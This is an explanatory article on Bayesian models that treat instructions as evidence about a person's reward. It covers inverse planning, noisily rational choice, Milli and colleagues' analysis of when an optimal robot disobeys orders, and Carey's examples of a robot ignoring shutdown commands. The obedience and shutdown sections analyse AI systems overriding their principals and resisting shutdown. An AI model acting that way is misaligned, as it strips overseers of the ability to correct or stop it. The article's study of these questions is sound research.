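# Treating commands as evidence about reward in Bayesian models of instruction

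## What it means to treat an instruction as evidence

A Bayesian model of instruction describes how a machine can infer what a person wants from their instructions. The machine starts with a set of goals the person might have and a probability for each. When the person gives an instruction, the machine raises the probability of the goals that would have made that instruction likely and lowers the rest. The model is named after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The person who gives the instruction is called the *principal*, and the robot or program that receives it and acts is called the *assistant*.

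*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a puzzle. A principal and a robot share a grid of rooms. Coloured gems lie behind locked doors, and each key opens doors of its own colour. The principal wants one of the gems but has not told the robot which. Three red keys are in view when she asks, "Can you pass me the red key?"

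One kind of assistant follows an instruction literally. Asked for a red key, it finds three and takes one, either at random or whichever is quickest to reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built both versions of this literal assistant to compare with their own system. Another kind treats the request as evidence of what the person wants. It infers which gem would have led her to ask for a red key, then takes whichever of the three keys gets her to that gem soonest.

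The two assistants differ less than they seem to, because even the literal one makes an inference. Taken strictly, the principal asked a question about the robot's abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry discusses the same kind of inference in "can you pass the salt", which we hear as a request because that best explains why anyone would ask. Both assistants infer a command from the principal's question, but only the non-literal one goes on to infer the reason for the command.

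A command isn't true or false, but the fact that someone gave it is evidence about what they want. The same entry gives an example derived from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the till the two lists match word for word, but the man's list is meant to guide what he buys, while the detective's is meant to record it. An instruction is like the shopping list. An assistant can learn from it without treating it as a record, because the evidence is the fact that she gave this instruction and not some other.

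Researchers have long tried to build systems that act on what a user intends. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) connect this goal to the "Do What I Mean" systems of 1970, which tried to follow a user's intent when it differed from the literal order. Their example is a self-driving car that should yield when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident. A robot that simply obeys would yield in both cases.

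Inference can also go wrong where a literal reading would have been safe. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) uses a block-building game in which instructions sometimes leave out a colour or a number. After "stack three blue blocks", an order for "two blocks" to the left of them seems to mean blue ones. Guesses like this are always right for one scripted speaker, but for the other, called Literal Lisa, they are wrong on eight of the twelve incomplete instructions. A builder that treats its guess as certain will keep failing her, which is a good reason to give the guess a probability that feedback can lower.

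### Bayes' rule for an utterance

A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions. One might begin with the robot picking up a key and handing it to the principal, who then opens a door. A *reward function*, written $r$, gives each trajectory a number for how much the principal wants it. In the key puzzle, one candidate $r$ gives high numbers to trajectories that quickly end with the yellow gem in her hand, and another does the same for the blue gem.

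Before the principal speaks, the assistant has a *prior* $P(r)$, its probability for each candidate. The *likelihood* $P(u \mid r)$ is the probability that she would say the utterance $u$ if $r$ were her true objective. The *posterior* $P(r \mid u)$ is the assistant's probability for $r$ once it has heard her. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(r \mid u) \propto P(u \mid r)\,P(r)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": multiply the two terms for every candidate, then rescale the results so that they sum to one.

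In a two-gem version of the puzzle, with invented numbers, the yellow gem is behind a red door and the blue gem is behind a blue door. The principal has been moving towards the blue gem, so the assistant starts with a probability of 0.7 that the principal wants the blue gem and 0.3 that they want the yellow one. Someone who wants the yellow gem asks for a red key 88% of the time and for a blue key, by mistake, the other 12%. For someone who wants the blue gem, the figures are reversed. The principal asks for a red key.

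- Yellow gem: 0.88 × 0.3 = 0.264
- Blue gem: 0.12 × 0.7 = 0.084

The two products sum to 0.348, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.76 for the yellow gem and 0.24 for the blue. Her one-sentence instruction has overturned the assistant's first guess. The assistant can then choose among the three red keys mostly by finding the shortest route to the yellow gem, so she didn't need to specify which key to bring.

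The assistant changed its belief because of the ratio between the likelihoods, 0.88 to 0.12, or about seven to one. If both gems had been behind red doors, she would have been equally likely to ask for a red key whichever gem she wanted, and the posterior would have equalled the prior. The request would still have been clear, but it would have carried no information about which gem she was after, and the assistant would have needed other evidence, such as where she was walking.

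### The noisily rational choice rule

The 88% has to come from somewhere. Nearly all the models in this field get it from one assumption about people, which is that they choose better options more often than worse ones but not every time. Researchers call such a person *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational. If $V_r(c)$ is the value of option $c$ under the reward function $r$, and $C$ is the set of options, then

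$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, V_r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, V_r(c'))}$$

The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ every exponential equals 1, so the person picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, the best option takes up more and more of the probability, and in the limit the person never misses it. Suppose that asking for the useful key has value 1, asking for the useless one has value 0, and these are the only two options. Then the two-gem example comes out like this:

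| β | Chance that someone who wants the yellow gem asks for a red key | Posterior for the yellow gem (prior 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

So $\beta$ controls how much the assistant trusts what the principal says. At zero, her speech is noise and the assistant learns nothing from it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that as $\beta$ approaches infinity, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the true reward function must rank the chosen option at least as high as every alternative. This is simple to compute with but brittle, because a single slip of the tongue would rule out the true objective and no later evidence could restore it.

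Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula by modeling a person who settles for good enough. They assume only that the person's choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average. The distribution that adds the least further assumption, which is the one with maximum entropy, then has this exponential form. A larger shortfall means a lower $\beta$. Psychologists and economists used the rule long before roboticists did, and it is still the default. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as the "standard" model of how an expert picks actions.

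This model is a convenient idealisation. Only differences in value affect the predicted choices, so adding ten to the value of every option changes nothing. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so choices alone cannot distinguish a principal who cares a great deal from one who chooses carefully, and the modeller has to fix one of the two scales by hand. Notation also differs between papers. Milli and colleagues divide by $\beta$ where Jeon and colleagues multiply by it, so a high $\beta$ in *Should Robots be Obedient?* describes an unreliable person.

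### From watching actions to hearing words

People were inferring objectives from behaviour this way before anyone applied the method to instructions. In machine learning, this is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for good behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem of recovering the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They found that behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward function, because many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including the useless one that assigns zero to everything and so makes every course of action equally good.

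Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, so Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning computes a posterior over reward functions instead of choosing one. The likelihood comes from modeling the demonstrator as noisily rational. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the practical benefits of this approach, including that the demonstrations can be partial or imperfect.

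Cognitive scientists arrived at much the same mathematics while developing a theory of how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) named it *inverse planning* in their paper *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Inverse planning reasons backwards from someone's actions to the goal that would have made them a sensible plan. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, which they were told was an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals. At various points the film paused and the viewers rated which goal the alien was heading for. The model assumed that each step carries a small penalty until the alien reaches its goal, so the alien tends to take the shortest path, with some noise. A version in which goals could occasionally change matched the viewers' ratings best.

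In some of the films in that experiment, a solid wall stood in the alien's way, and the alien went round it. In others, the wall had a gap, but the alien took exactly the same path. Viewers gave goal B a noticeably lower probability when there was a gap, because an alien bound for B could have gone straight through. Their inference therefore depended on the option the alien had passed up as well as the path it took.

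The philosopher Paul Grice wanted to see talking as "a special case or variety of purposive, indeed rational, behavior", and Goodman and Frank (2016) adopt this view in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*. In their account, a listener applies Bayes' rule to an utterance, assuming that the speaker chose it from a set of alternatives in a noisily rational way. They add that this describes what listeners assume, perhaps optimistically, and that how rational speakers actually are is a separate question.

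When the alien takes a step, the map gives the value of that step. But a reward function assigns values to trajectories, and an utterance such as "Can you pass me the red key?" isn't a trajectory. Jeon and colleagues therefore use a *grounding*, which maps each utterance to the robot behaviours it refers to or permits. The value of an utterance is the average reward of those behaviours. They treat the off switch the same way, mapping a button press to the trajectory in which the robot stays where it is from that moment on.

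Grounding is one of several answers. In Goodman and Frank's basic model, an utterance is worth more the more confident it makes a literal-minded listener of the truth, even if that truth is of no use. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) instead models a speaker who maximises the reward she expects from the listener's later actions. An accurate remark that changes nobody's behaviour therefore scores well in the first model but adds no expected reward in the second.

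Instructions add to the evidence from a person's behavior. *Masked IRL* (2025) argues that demonstrations and instructions are each too ambiguous alone, and uses each to clarify the other. In a kitchen example from *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a person says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil. Rice and pasta both fit the remark, but the robot considers pasta more likely, and it becomes more confident when the person drops pasta into the pot. It still has to ask about the sauce.

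### The parts of a model

Anyone who builds an assistant of this kind has to supply the same few components. The first is the *hypothesis space*, the set of objectives the assistant can consider. Bayes' rule only reweights objectives already in this set, so an objective that starts with probability zero stays at zero, however plainly the principal states it. Listing the possible objectives is easy when the task involves four gems but harder for a household. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) identify reliance on handwritten goal lists as the limitation that keeps classic Bayesian systems from handling open-ended language.

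The likelihood requires both a grounding and a *choice set*, the options the principal is assumed to have picked from. In the two-gem example the set held only two sentences, which is unrealistically few, and every probability in the table depends on it. Designers have to guess the set because they can't observe what a speaker considered saying, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead to worse inferences about the reward.

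Last, the assistant needs a rule for choosing an action from the posterior. The usual rule is to pick the action with the highest expected reward. If the yellow gem has probability 0.76, and the right key is worth 1 and the wrong key 0, bringing the red key is the better choice. But if the wrong key is worth −5, say because it jams the lock, the expected reward of bringing the red key falls to 0.76 − 1.2 = −0.44, and the assistant would do better to wait or ask.

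The same rule can also lead an assistant to override a literal request. Suppose it had started out 95% sure that the principal wanted the blue gem. Her request for a red key then raises the probability of the yellow gem only from 0.05 to 0.28, and with no penalty for mistakes, the best action is to bring the blue key. The assistant understands the word "red", but a slip of the tongue is the more likely explanation given these numbers. The principal gets the key she needs if the 95% was well founded, but if it came from a poor model of her, the assistant has overruled a plain request for no good reason.

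## Orders as noisy choices of the robot's action

A robot that treats orders as evidence about reward will sometimes disobey one, and Milli and colleagues worked out when doing so benefits the person giving the orders. In their model, that person, the principal, supervises a robot over many rounds, each with a new situation and a list of possible actions. The principal orders one of the actions, and the robot either carries it out or picks a different one. The robot and the principal share the same reward, so their interests never conflict. But only the principal knows what the reward depends on, and the robot has to learn it from the orders.

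Every action has *features*, which are measurable properties such as how long it takes or how much noise it makes. The reward is a weighted sum of these. If $\phi(a)$ is the list of features of action $a$ and $\theta$ is the list of weights, then

$$r(a) = \theta \cdot \phi(a) = \theta_1\phi_1(a) + \theta_2\phi_2(a) + \dots$$

The weights stay the same from round to round while the actions on offer change, so learning the objective means learning $\theta$. The principal's orders follow the noisily rational rule, with the robot's own list of actions $A$ as the choice set:

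$$P(o \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta\cdot\phi(o))}{\sum_{a \in A}\exp(\beta\,\theta\cdot\phi(a))}$$

Because Milli and colleagues divide by $\beta$, the value of 2 in their simulations becomes 0.5 here.

They call the general version a supervision POMDP. (A partially observable Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of acting when something relevant is hidden, in this case $\theta$.) Their theorems concern a simpler version in which each situation is independent of the one before, so nothing the robot does now can improve its position later. The orders also arrive whatever it does, so it can't act to learn faster. It only has to pick the best action for the current round.

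### An order obeyed and an order overruled

Suppose a household robot has time for one job: watering the garden (A) or bringing in the washing (B). Under hypothesis 1 the principal cares about the garden, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 0. Under hypothesis 2 she cares about the washing, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 4. With $\beta = 0.5$, the principal orders A. The likelihoods are

$$P(A \mid 1) = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}} = 0.73 \qquad P(A \mid 2) = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{2}} = 0.12$$

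With equal priors, the robot's posterior for hypothesis 1 is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86. Watering the garden then has an expected reward of about 1.7, compared with about 0.6 for bringing in the washing, so the robot obeys.

Now suppose that the robot started with a prior of only 0.1 for hypothesis 1. The same order raises that to 0.41. Watering the garden then has an expected reward of about 0.8, against about 2.4 for bringing in the washing. The robot therefore disobeys the order and brings in the washing, even though the order quadrupled its probability that she cares about the garden. Bringing in the washing is worth twice as much to a principal who cares about the washing as watering is to one who cares about the garden, so the robot has to be more than two-thirds sure of hypothesis 1 before it waters the garden.

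There is a shorter way to do this calculation. Each weight enters the reward only once, as a multiplier, so the expected reward of an action equals its reward under the average weights:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta\cdot\phi(a) \mid \text{orders}] = \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \text{orders}]\cdot\phi(a)$$

The average on the right is the *posterior mean*. In the second case it gives the garden a weight of 0.8 and the washing a weight of 2.4. Neither hypothesis contains those weights, but acting on them gives the principal the highest expected reward, so the optimal robot in the model acts on the posterior mean. This shortcut depends on the reward being linear in the weights; otherwise the robot would have to average the rewards themselves.

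### Why any gain requires disobedience

Milli and colleagues define the *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward that the principal can expect from the robot's choice compared with simple compliance:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\,r(a) - r(o)\,]$$

When the robot complies, $a$ and $o$ are the same action and the difference is zero. Any gain must therefore come from rounds in which the robot takes a different action, so a robot that always obeys can never make better decisions than its principal.

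For the optimal robot, $\Delta$ is never negative, because it can always obey and departs from the order only when it expects more from another action. With the prior of 0.1, it brings in the washing whatever the principal orders, which earns 3.6 on average. An obedient robot would earn about 3.3, and the optimal robot gains the difference by disobeying 18% of orders.

That gain is an average over principals, weighted by the robot's prior. The one in ten who really cares about the garden gets nothing from this robot in the first round, although she orders the right job 73% of the time. The theorem assumes that the robot's prior and its model of the principal are both correct, so the guarantee no longer holds if such principals are more common than the robot believes.

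Milli and colleagues also prove that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the principal is perfectly rational. A perfectly rational principal only orders the best action, so each order rules out every $\theta$ under which another action would be better. The ordered action is then best under every remaining $\theta$, and therefore under their average, so the robot obeys. This argument proves only the "if" direction.

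The other direction requires many rounds. If the principal sometimes errs, her orders still tend to favour better actions, so the robot can learn $\theta$ from them over time, provided its prior gave the true weights some probability. Once it knows $\theta$ well enough, it can recognise a mistaken order and choose a better action. In a single round, the optimal robot may well obey every order from a fallible principal. With equal priors in the garden example, it does whichever job she orders, so its advantage is zero.

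In the long run, any robot that acts on an estimate of $\theta$ that converges to the truth gains the largest possible advantage, even if it isn't the optimal robot. The rate at which it obeys converges to the rate at which orders are right. There is eventually more to gain with a less reliable principal, but the gain takes longer to arrive because her orders are noisier evidence. Milli and colleagues show this in simulations of up to 500 rounds, with $\beta$ set between 0.1 and 1.

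### Three estimates of what the principal wants

Computing a full posterior can be very expensive in a complex environment, so a designer may prefer a robot that settles on one best guess. The *maximum a posteriori* estimate, or MAP, is the single most probable $\theta$ once the robot has combined its prior with the orders. The *maximum likelihood* estimate leaves out the prior and takes the $\theta$ under which the orders were most probable. After an order to water the garden, the three kinds of robot behave like this:

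| Prior for hypothesis 1 | Posterior | Posterior mean | MAP | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | obeys | obeys | obeys |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | disobeys | obeys | obeys |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | disobeys | disobeys | obeys |

In the middle row, the MAP robot acts as if the garden were certainly the right choice and ignores a 39% chance of losing something worth twice as much. This makes it more obedient than the optimal robot here, but ignoring the less likely hypothesis can also make it less obedient. Suppose the prior for hypothesis 1 is 0.8 and the principal orders the washing. The order lowers the probability of hypothesis 1 to 0.55. The MAP robot still waters the garden, while the posterior mean favours the washing, as ordered.

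The maximum-likelihood robot obeys in every row, and Milli and colleagues prove that it obeys any first order that is *undominated*, meaning that some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one available. Imagine three actions with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Weights that favour high scores make the third action best, and weights that favour low scores make the first one best, but no weights make the middle action better than both of the others. A robot that acts on any estimate of $\theta$ will therefore never carry out an order for the middle action, because it cannot represent a person who would want that.

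If the first order is undominated, the maximum likelihood robot carries it out. Some weights make the ordered action best, and scaling them up makes the order more and more probable. The proof sets a large limit on the size of the weights, since they would otherwise grow forever. The maximum likelihood estimate must therefore be one under which the ordered action is best. A robot that uses the posterior mean or the MAP estimate might not obey, because a strong enough prior can outweigh any single order. So if any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights obeys the first order, the maximum likelihood robot does too.

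Milli and colleagues like this property because it gives the principal the benefit of the doubt early on, when the robot knows least. But the robot also ignores good prior knowledge. In the example with the prior of 0.1, it starts out earning 3.3 when it could earn 3.6.

Their main simulations follow a maximum likelihood robot that chooses among ten actions, each with ten features. They drew the principal's weights and the actions' features from normal distributions. Over 100 rounds, the advantage rose towards its maximum, while obedience fell from about 1 until the robot complied only when the order was the best action. This could unsettle the principal, because a robot that has learned her preferences well and one that has learned the wrong preferences would both seem to grow less obedient over time.

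### Misjudging how reliable the principal is

The robot also needs a value for $\beta$, and the designer may get it wrong. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) describes how the optimal robot obeys too much if it overrates the principal's reliability and too little if it underrates it. In the garden example with the prior of 0.1, a robot that assumed $\beta = 1$ instead of 0.5 would reach a posterior of 0.84 and water the garden. With equal priors, a robot that assumed $\beta = 0.1$ would reach only 0.58 and bring in the washing.

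The maximum likelihood robot does the same thing whatever $\beta$ it assumes. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward, so a robot that assumes twice the $\beta$ fits the orders equally well with weights $\theta$ half as large. Halving every weight does not change the ranking of actions, so the robot makes the same choice. With a prior over $\theta$, the assumed $\beta$ can change the choice, because the prior favours some sizes of $\theta$ over others.

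The argument needs a hypothesis space that contains every rescaled version of each $\theta$. The result does not hold with only the two garden hypotheses. After two orders for the garden and three for the washing, a maximum likelihood robot would choose hypothesis 2 if it assumed $\beta = 0.1$ and hypothesis 1 if it assumed $\beta = 1$.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general and less comforting result. They ask when a wrong model of the demonstrator still yields a reward function that correctly ranks every possible way of behaving. The noisily rational model does so only if its sole error is in $\beta$, though the true $\beta$ may vary with what the person wants. Their theorem assumes the robot already knows exactly how often the person chooses each action, so collecting more orders wouldn't help.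 If a principal's mistakes tend in one direction, for example because she always underestimates how long a job takes, the robot may learn the wrong ranking.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) first estimated $\beta$ from feedback that people gave while pursuing a reward the robot already knew, then used that estimate to learn an unknown reward. The fitted $\beta$ improved learning over a default value of 1, even when the person had systematic biases that no value of $\beta$ describes exactly, so a noisily rational model that is wrong in Skalse and Abate's sense can still be worth tuning.

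Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating $\beta$ does more damage than underestimating it, since an overconfident robot treats a person's mistakes as reliable evidence of what they want. They therefore advise designers to err on the low side. This advice is in tension with Hadfield-Menell's point that a low $\beta$ makes a robot too disobedient. Whether guessing low is safe depends on the robot's prior. Ghosal and colleagues' analysis uses a uniform prior, so a robot that trusts orders less merely stays undecided. A robot with a strong prior acts on that prior instead, so a low $\beta$ makes it overrule people more often.

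### Features the robot doesn't know about

A wrong $\beta$ is a milder problem than a missing feature. Suppose a robot judges routes through the house only by their length, and its owner orders the middle-length route because the other two pass a sleeping baby. No weight on length makes the middle route best, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes the short route or the long one, however often the owner repeats the order.

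Milli and colleagues varied how many features the maximum likelihood robot could see, from one to twenty, while the true reward depended on ten. A robot that lacked features obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage could turn negative, meaning that the principal would have done better with a robot that simply followed orders. Hadfield-Menell reports that extra features made no difference at first. By round 10 they reduced reward somewhat, because the robot was obeying orders it could have corrected, but by round 100 that loss had gone. The robot with missing features never recovered and kept "correcting" orders that were right.

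Geometry explains the early difference. With a single feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest scores can ever be best, so eight of the ten possible orders look like mistakes. With ten features and ten randomly drawn actions, some set of weights makes any given action best, and further features change nothing about that. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards too many features. (How a robot might acquire the right ones is a separate problem.)

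Milli and colleagues also propose a way to test whether the robot's features are adequate. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether a maximum likelihood estimate based on each order alone would have led it to choose the same action. If its features are adequate, the actions should nearly always match. If they differ too often, the robot stops using its own model and obeys every order from then on. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the untested one when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't. The test works only because of the first-order guarantee, which they give as another reason for preferring maximum likelihood to the optimal estimate.

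A later method looks for the same gap by estimating $\beta$ along with the objective. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries cups close to the table. The robot has no feature for distance to the table, so the pushes look nearly random under every hypothesis it has, and its estimate of $\beta$ is low. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), when the estimate falls below a set threshold, the robot stops adjusting its weights and learns a new feature instead.

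These methods reverse the meaning of a low $\beta$. Milli and colleagues use it to describe a careless principal, whose orders the robot has more reason to overrule, while Bobu and colleagues treat it as a sign that the robot doesn't understand a person who may be careful. The robot can't always distinguish the two cases from the orders alone. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that it may mistake a missing feature for slight noise, particularly when its hypothesis space is rich enough to explain almost any single input.

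Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that even a robot with a built-in test has to rely on the rest of its software. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows.) Suppose a programming error makes the robot confuse a good action with a bad one, and it always performs the bad one. The principal orders the good action throughout the trial period. The robot's model predicts every order perfectly, so the robot passes the test and then performs the bad action every round. If the good action is shutting down, nobody can turn the robot off by ordering it to shut down.

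Another of Carey's examples involves a sign error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 depending on what the principal wants. In 10% of cases, the programmers have flipped a sign, and the robot computes 54 where the true value is −50. The risky action then looks better to the robot under every hypothesis, so it ignores any order to take the safe one. Losses from these cases alone average 2.5 overall, more than the maximum reward of 2. A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot treats it as just more evidence about the reward.

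Carey shows that hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown command can make the game worth playing again, unless the robot finds a way to avoid situations in which the principal can give that command. He recommends a small, separately verified module that handles shutdown and doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs about reward. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts Milli and colleagues with Carey on whether reading a shutdown order as evidence is desirable or a flaw. The two sides agree on the mathematics, and Milli and colleagues themselves recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. The remaining dispute is whether any order should be exempt from inference altogether.

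### What counts as an order

In this model, the robot's only reason to disobey is that the principal would be better off by her own standards. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes cases that don't fit. A robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn although its passenger urgently needs to reach a hospital. A nurse robot leaves a request for water unanswered because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest. Neither robot thinks the person is mistaken about what they want. The model's reward also depends only on what the robot does, not on what the principal ordered, so being overruled does not in itself make her worse off, though real people may well mind it.

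The largest simplification of language is that an order is the label of one action on a list that both sides can see. The robot never has to work out which action the principal means or guess what else she could have ordered. "Can you pass me the red key?" is not an order here, because it doesn't specify which of the three red keys to bring. The formula for $P(o \mid \theta)$ assigns a probability to bringing each key, but it doesn't assign one to the sentence.

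## Utterances as choices from a set of alternatives

In Milli and colleagues' model, the value of an order is the value of the ordered action. "Avoid the rug" can't be valued this way because it permits many routes without specifying one. Jeon and colleagues instead value it through its grounding, in a model they call *reward-rational implicit choice*. The choice is "implicit" because the principal never sees a list of options, but by giving one instruction she passes over the others she could have given.

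The grounding, written $\psi$, turns each option into a probability distribution over trajectories. For "avoid the rug", Jeon and colleagues take every trajectory that misses the rug and weight them all equally. The sentence is worth their average reward, and the noisily rational rule gives the probability that the principal picks it from the choice set $C$:

$$P(u \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(u)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{u' \in C}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(u')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

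Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, and $\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(u)}$ means the average over the trajectories that $u$ permits. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior gives the posterior, as before.

Giving the permitted routes equal weight assumes that the principal picks her words for a robot that will choose among those routes at random. "Avoid the rug" permits a direct route round the rug, but it also permits wandering about and never arriving, which lowers the average reward. The real robot instead uses the posterior to work out which of the permitted routes she would like best.

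The hard constraints that arise as $\beta$ approaches infinity are now inequalities between averages, one for each alternative $u'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(u)}[r(\xi)] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(u')}[r(\xi)]$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each inequality rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses constraints of this kind to choose environments and feedback that will teach a robot a lot about the reward.

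The same recipe covers behaviour that involves no words at all:

| What the person does | What else they could have done | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Says "avoid the rug" | Given any other instruction in the set | All trajectories that miss the rug, equally weighted |
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrated any other route | The route itself |
| Presses the off switch | Left it alone | The robot stops and stays where it is |

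Leaving the off switch alone corresponds to the trajectory the robot was about to follow. Pressing it therefore expresses a preference between two trajectories, and the robot can learn that the rest of its plan was worse than standing still. Because every kind of feedback becomes a comparison of trajectories, a designer can see what the robot can learn from each. In Jeon and colleagues' rug example, a choice between two routes that both reach the goal gives information about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration gives information about both, since the person could have shown a route that stopped short.

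### Why "do not go into the water" doesn't mean "stand still"

A robot can obey the command "do not go into the water" by standing still. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said that instead.

Suppose the robot has three options: stand still, walk round the water to the goal, or wade through it to the goal. To a principal who wants the goal reached dry, these are worth 0, 2 and −2. To one who wants stillness, they are worth 2, 0 and −2. The principal has three sentences to choose from, each worth the average of what it permits:

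| Sentence | Permits | Value if she wants the goal reached dry | Value if she wants stillness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not go into the water" | Standing still, walking round | 1 | 1 |
| "Stay where you are" | Standing still | 0 | 2 |
| "Go to the goal" | Walking round, wading | 0 | −1 |

She says "do not go into the water". With $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods are

$$P(u \mid \text{dry goal}) = \frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0+e^0} = 0.58 \qquad P(u \mid \text{stillness}) = \frac{e^1}{e^1+e^2+e^{-1}} = 0.26$$

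Equal priors therefore become posteriors of 0.69 for the dry goal and 0.31 for stillness. Before she spoke, standing still and walking round each had an expected reward of 1. Now walking round has an expected reward of 1.38 and standing still 0.62, so the robot walks round.

The sentence she used has the same value under both hypotheses, so all the evidence comes from the sentences she didn't use. Most of it comes from "stay where you are", which would have been a much better choice for someone who wanted stillness. If she were perfectly rational, the robot would rule out stillness, because under that hypothesis the sentence she used has a value of 1 and "stay where you are" has a value of 2.

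### Speakers who inform and speakers who want results

Linguists call this kind of reasoning *pragmatic*. The standard Bayesian model of it is Goodman and Frank's *Rational Speech Acts*, which has three layers. A *literal listener* uses only the conventional meaning of the words. A speaker chooses words based on how that listener would interpret them. A *pragmatic listener* then uses Bayes' rule to infer why the speaker chose those words.

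*Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) uses the model to explain why "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are. With three apples, "some" is literally true if one, two or three are red, so a literal listener with no other information gives each a probability of one third. The speaker favours words that lead this listener to give the truth a high probability. If all three apples are red, "all" would give the truth a probability of 1 and "some" only one third, so with a rationality parameter of 1 she says "some" a quarter of the time. If one or two are red, "all" and "none" are both false, so she always says "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" and reasons backwards from these choices gives "all three are red" a probability of one ninth, down from one third.

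They tested the theory by asking 50 people to split $100 in bets among the possible answers to questions such as how many of Laura's three letters contained checks, after Laura had said that some did. When she had opened all three, people bet less on three than on two. When she had opened only one or two, this difference disappeared, as the model predicts, because she couldn't have known whether all of them contained checks. An assistant that infers meaning from what its principal didn't say therefore also needs some idea of what the principal knows.

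Jeon and colleagues write that their treatment of language is "in fact equivalent" to Rational Speech Acts. The layers do match: the imaginary robot that picks at random is the literal listener, and the robot that learns the reward is the pragmatic one. But Goodman and Stuhlmüller's speaker maximises information instead of reward. To her, an utterance is worth the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the true state $s$:

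$$U(u, s) = \ln P_{\text{literal}}(s \mid u)$$

The water example gives a different result if the true state is the trajectory the principal wants, rather than her reward. If she wants the robot to walk round the water, "do not go into the water" and "go to the goal" each give that trajectory a probability of one half, so an informative speaker uses them equally often. If she wants the robot to stay still, "stay where you are" gives that trajectory twice the probability that the water sentence does, so she uses the water sentence a third of the time. When the robot hears the water sentence, its posterior for the dry goal is therefore 0.60, compared with 0.69 in the reward version.

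If wading would destroy the robot and were worth −20 to the principal who wants the goal reached dry, she would have a stronger reason not to say "go to the goal," and the reward version's figure would rise to 0.74. The informative version's figure would stay at 0.60, because that version does not account for how bad a wrong outcome is. It also assumes that she never says anything false. In the reward version, a principal who wants the dry goal still says "stay where you are" 21% of the time, so the robot keeps some doubt after hearing it. The two models are equivalent only in structure, and there is good reason to use the reward version for an assistant whose mistakes differ in severity.

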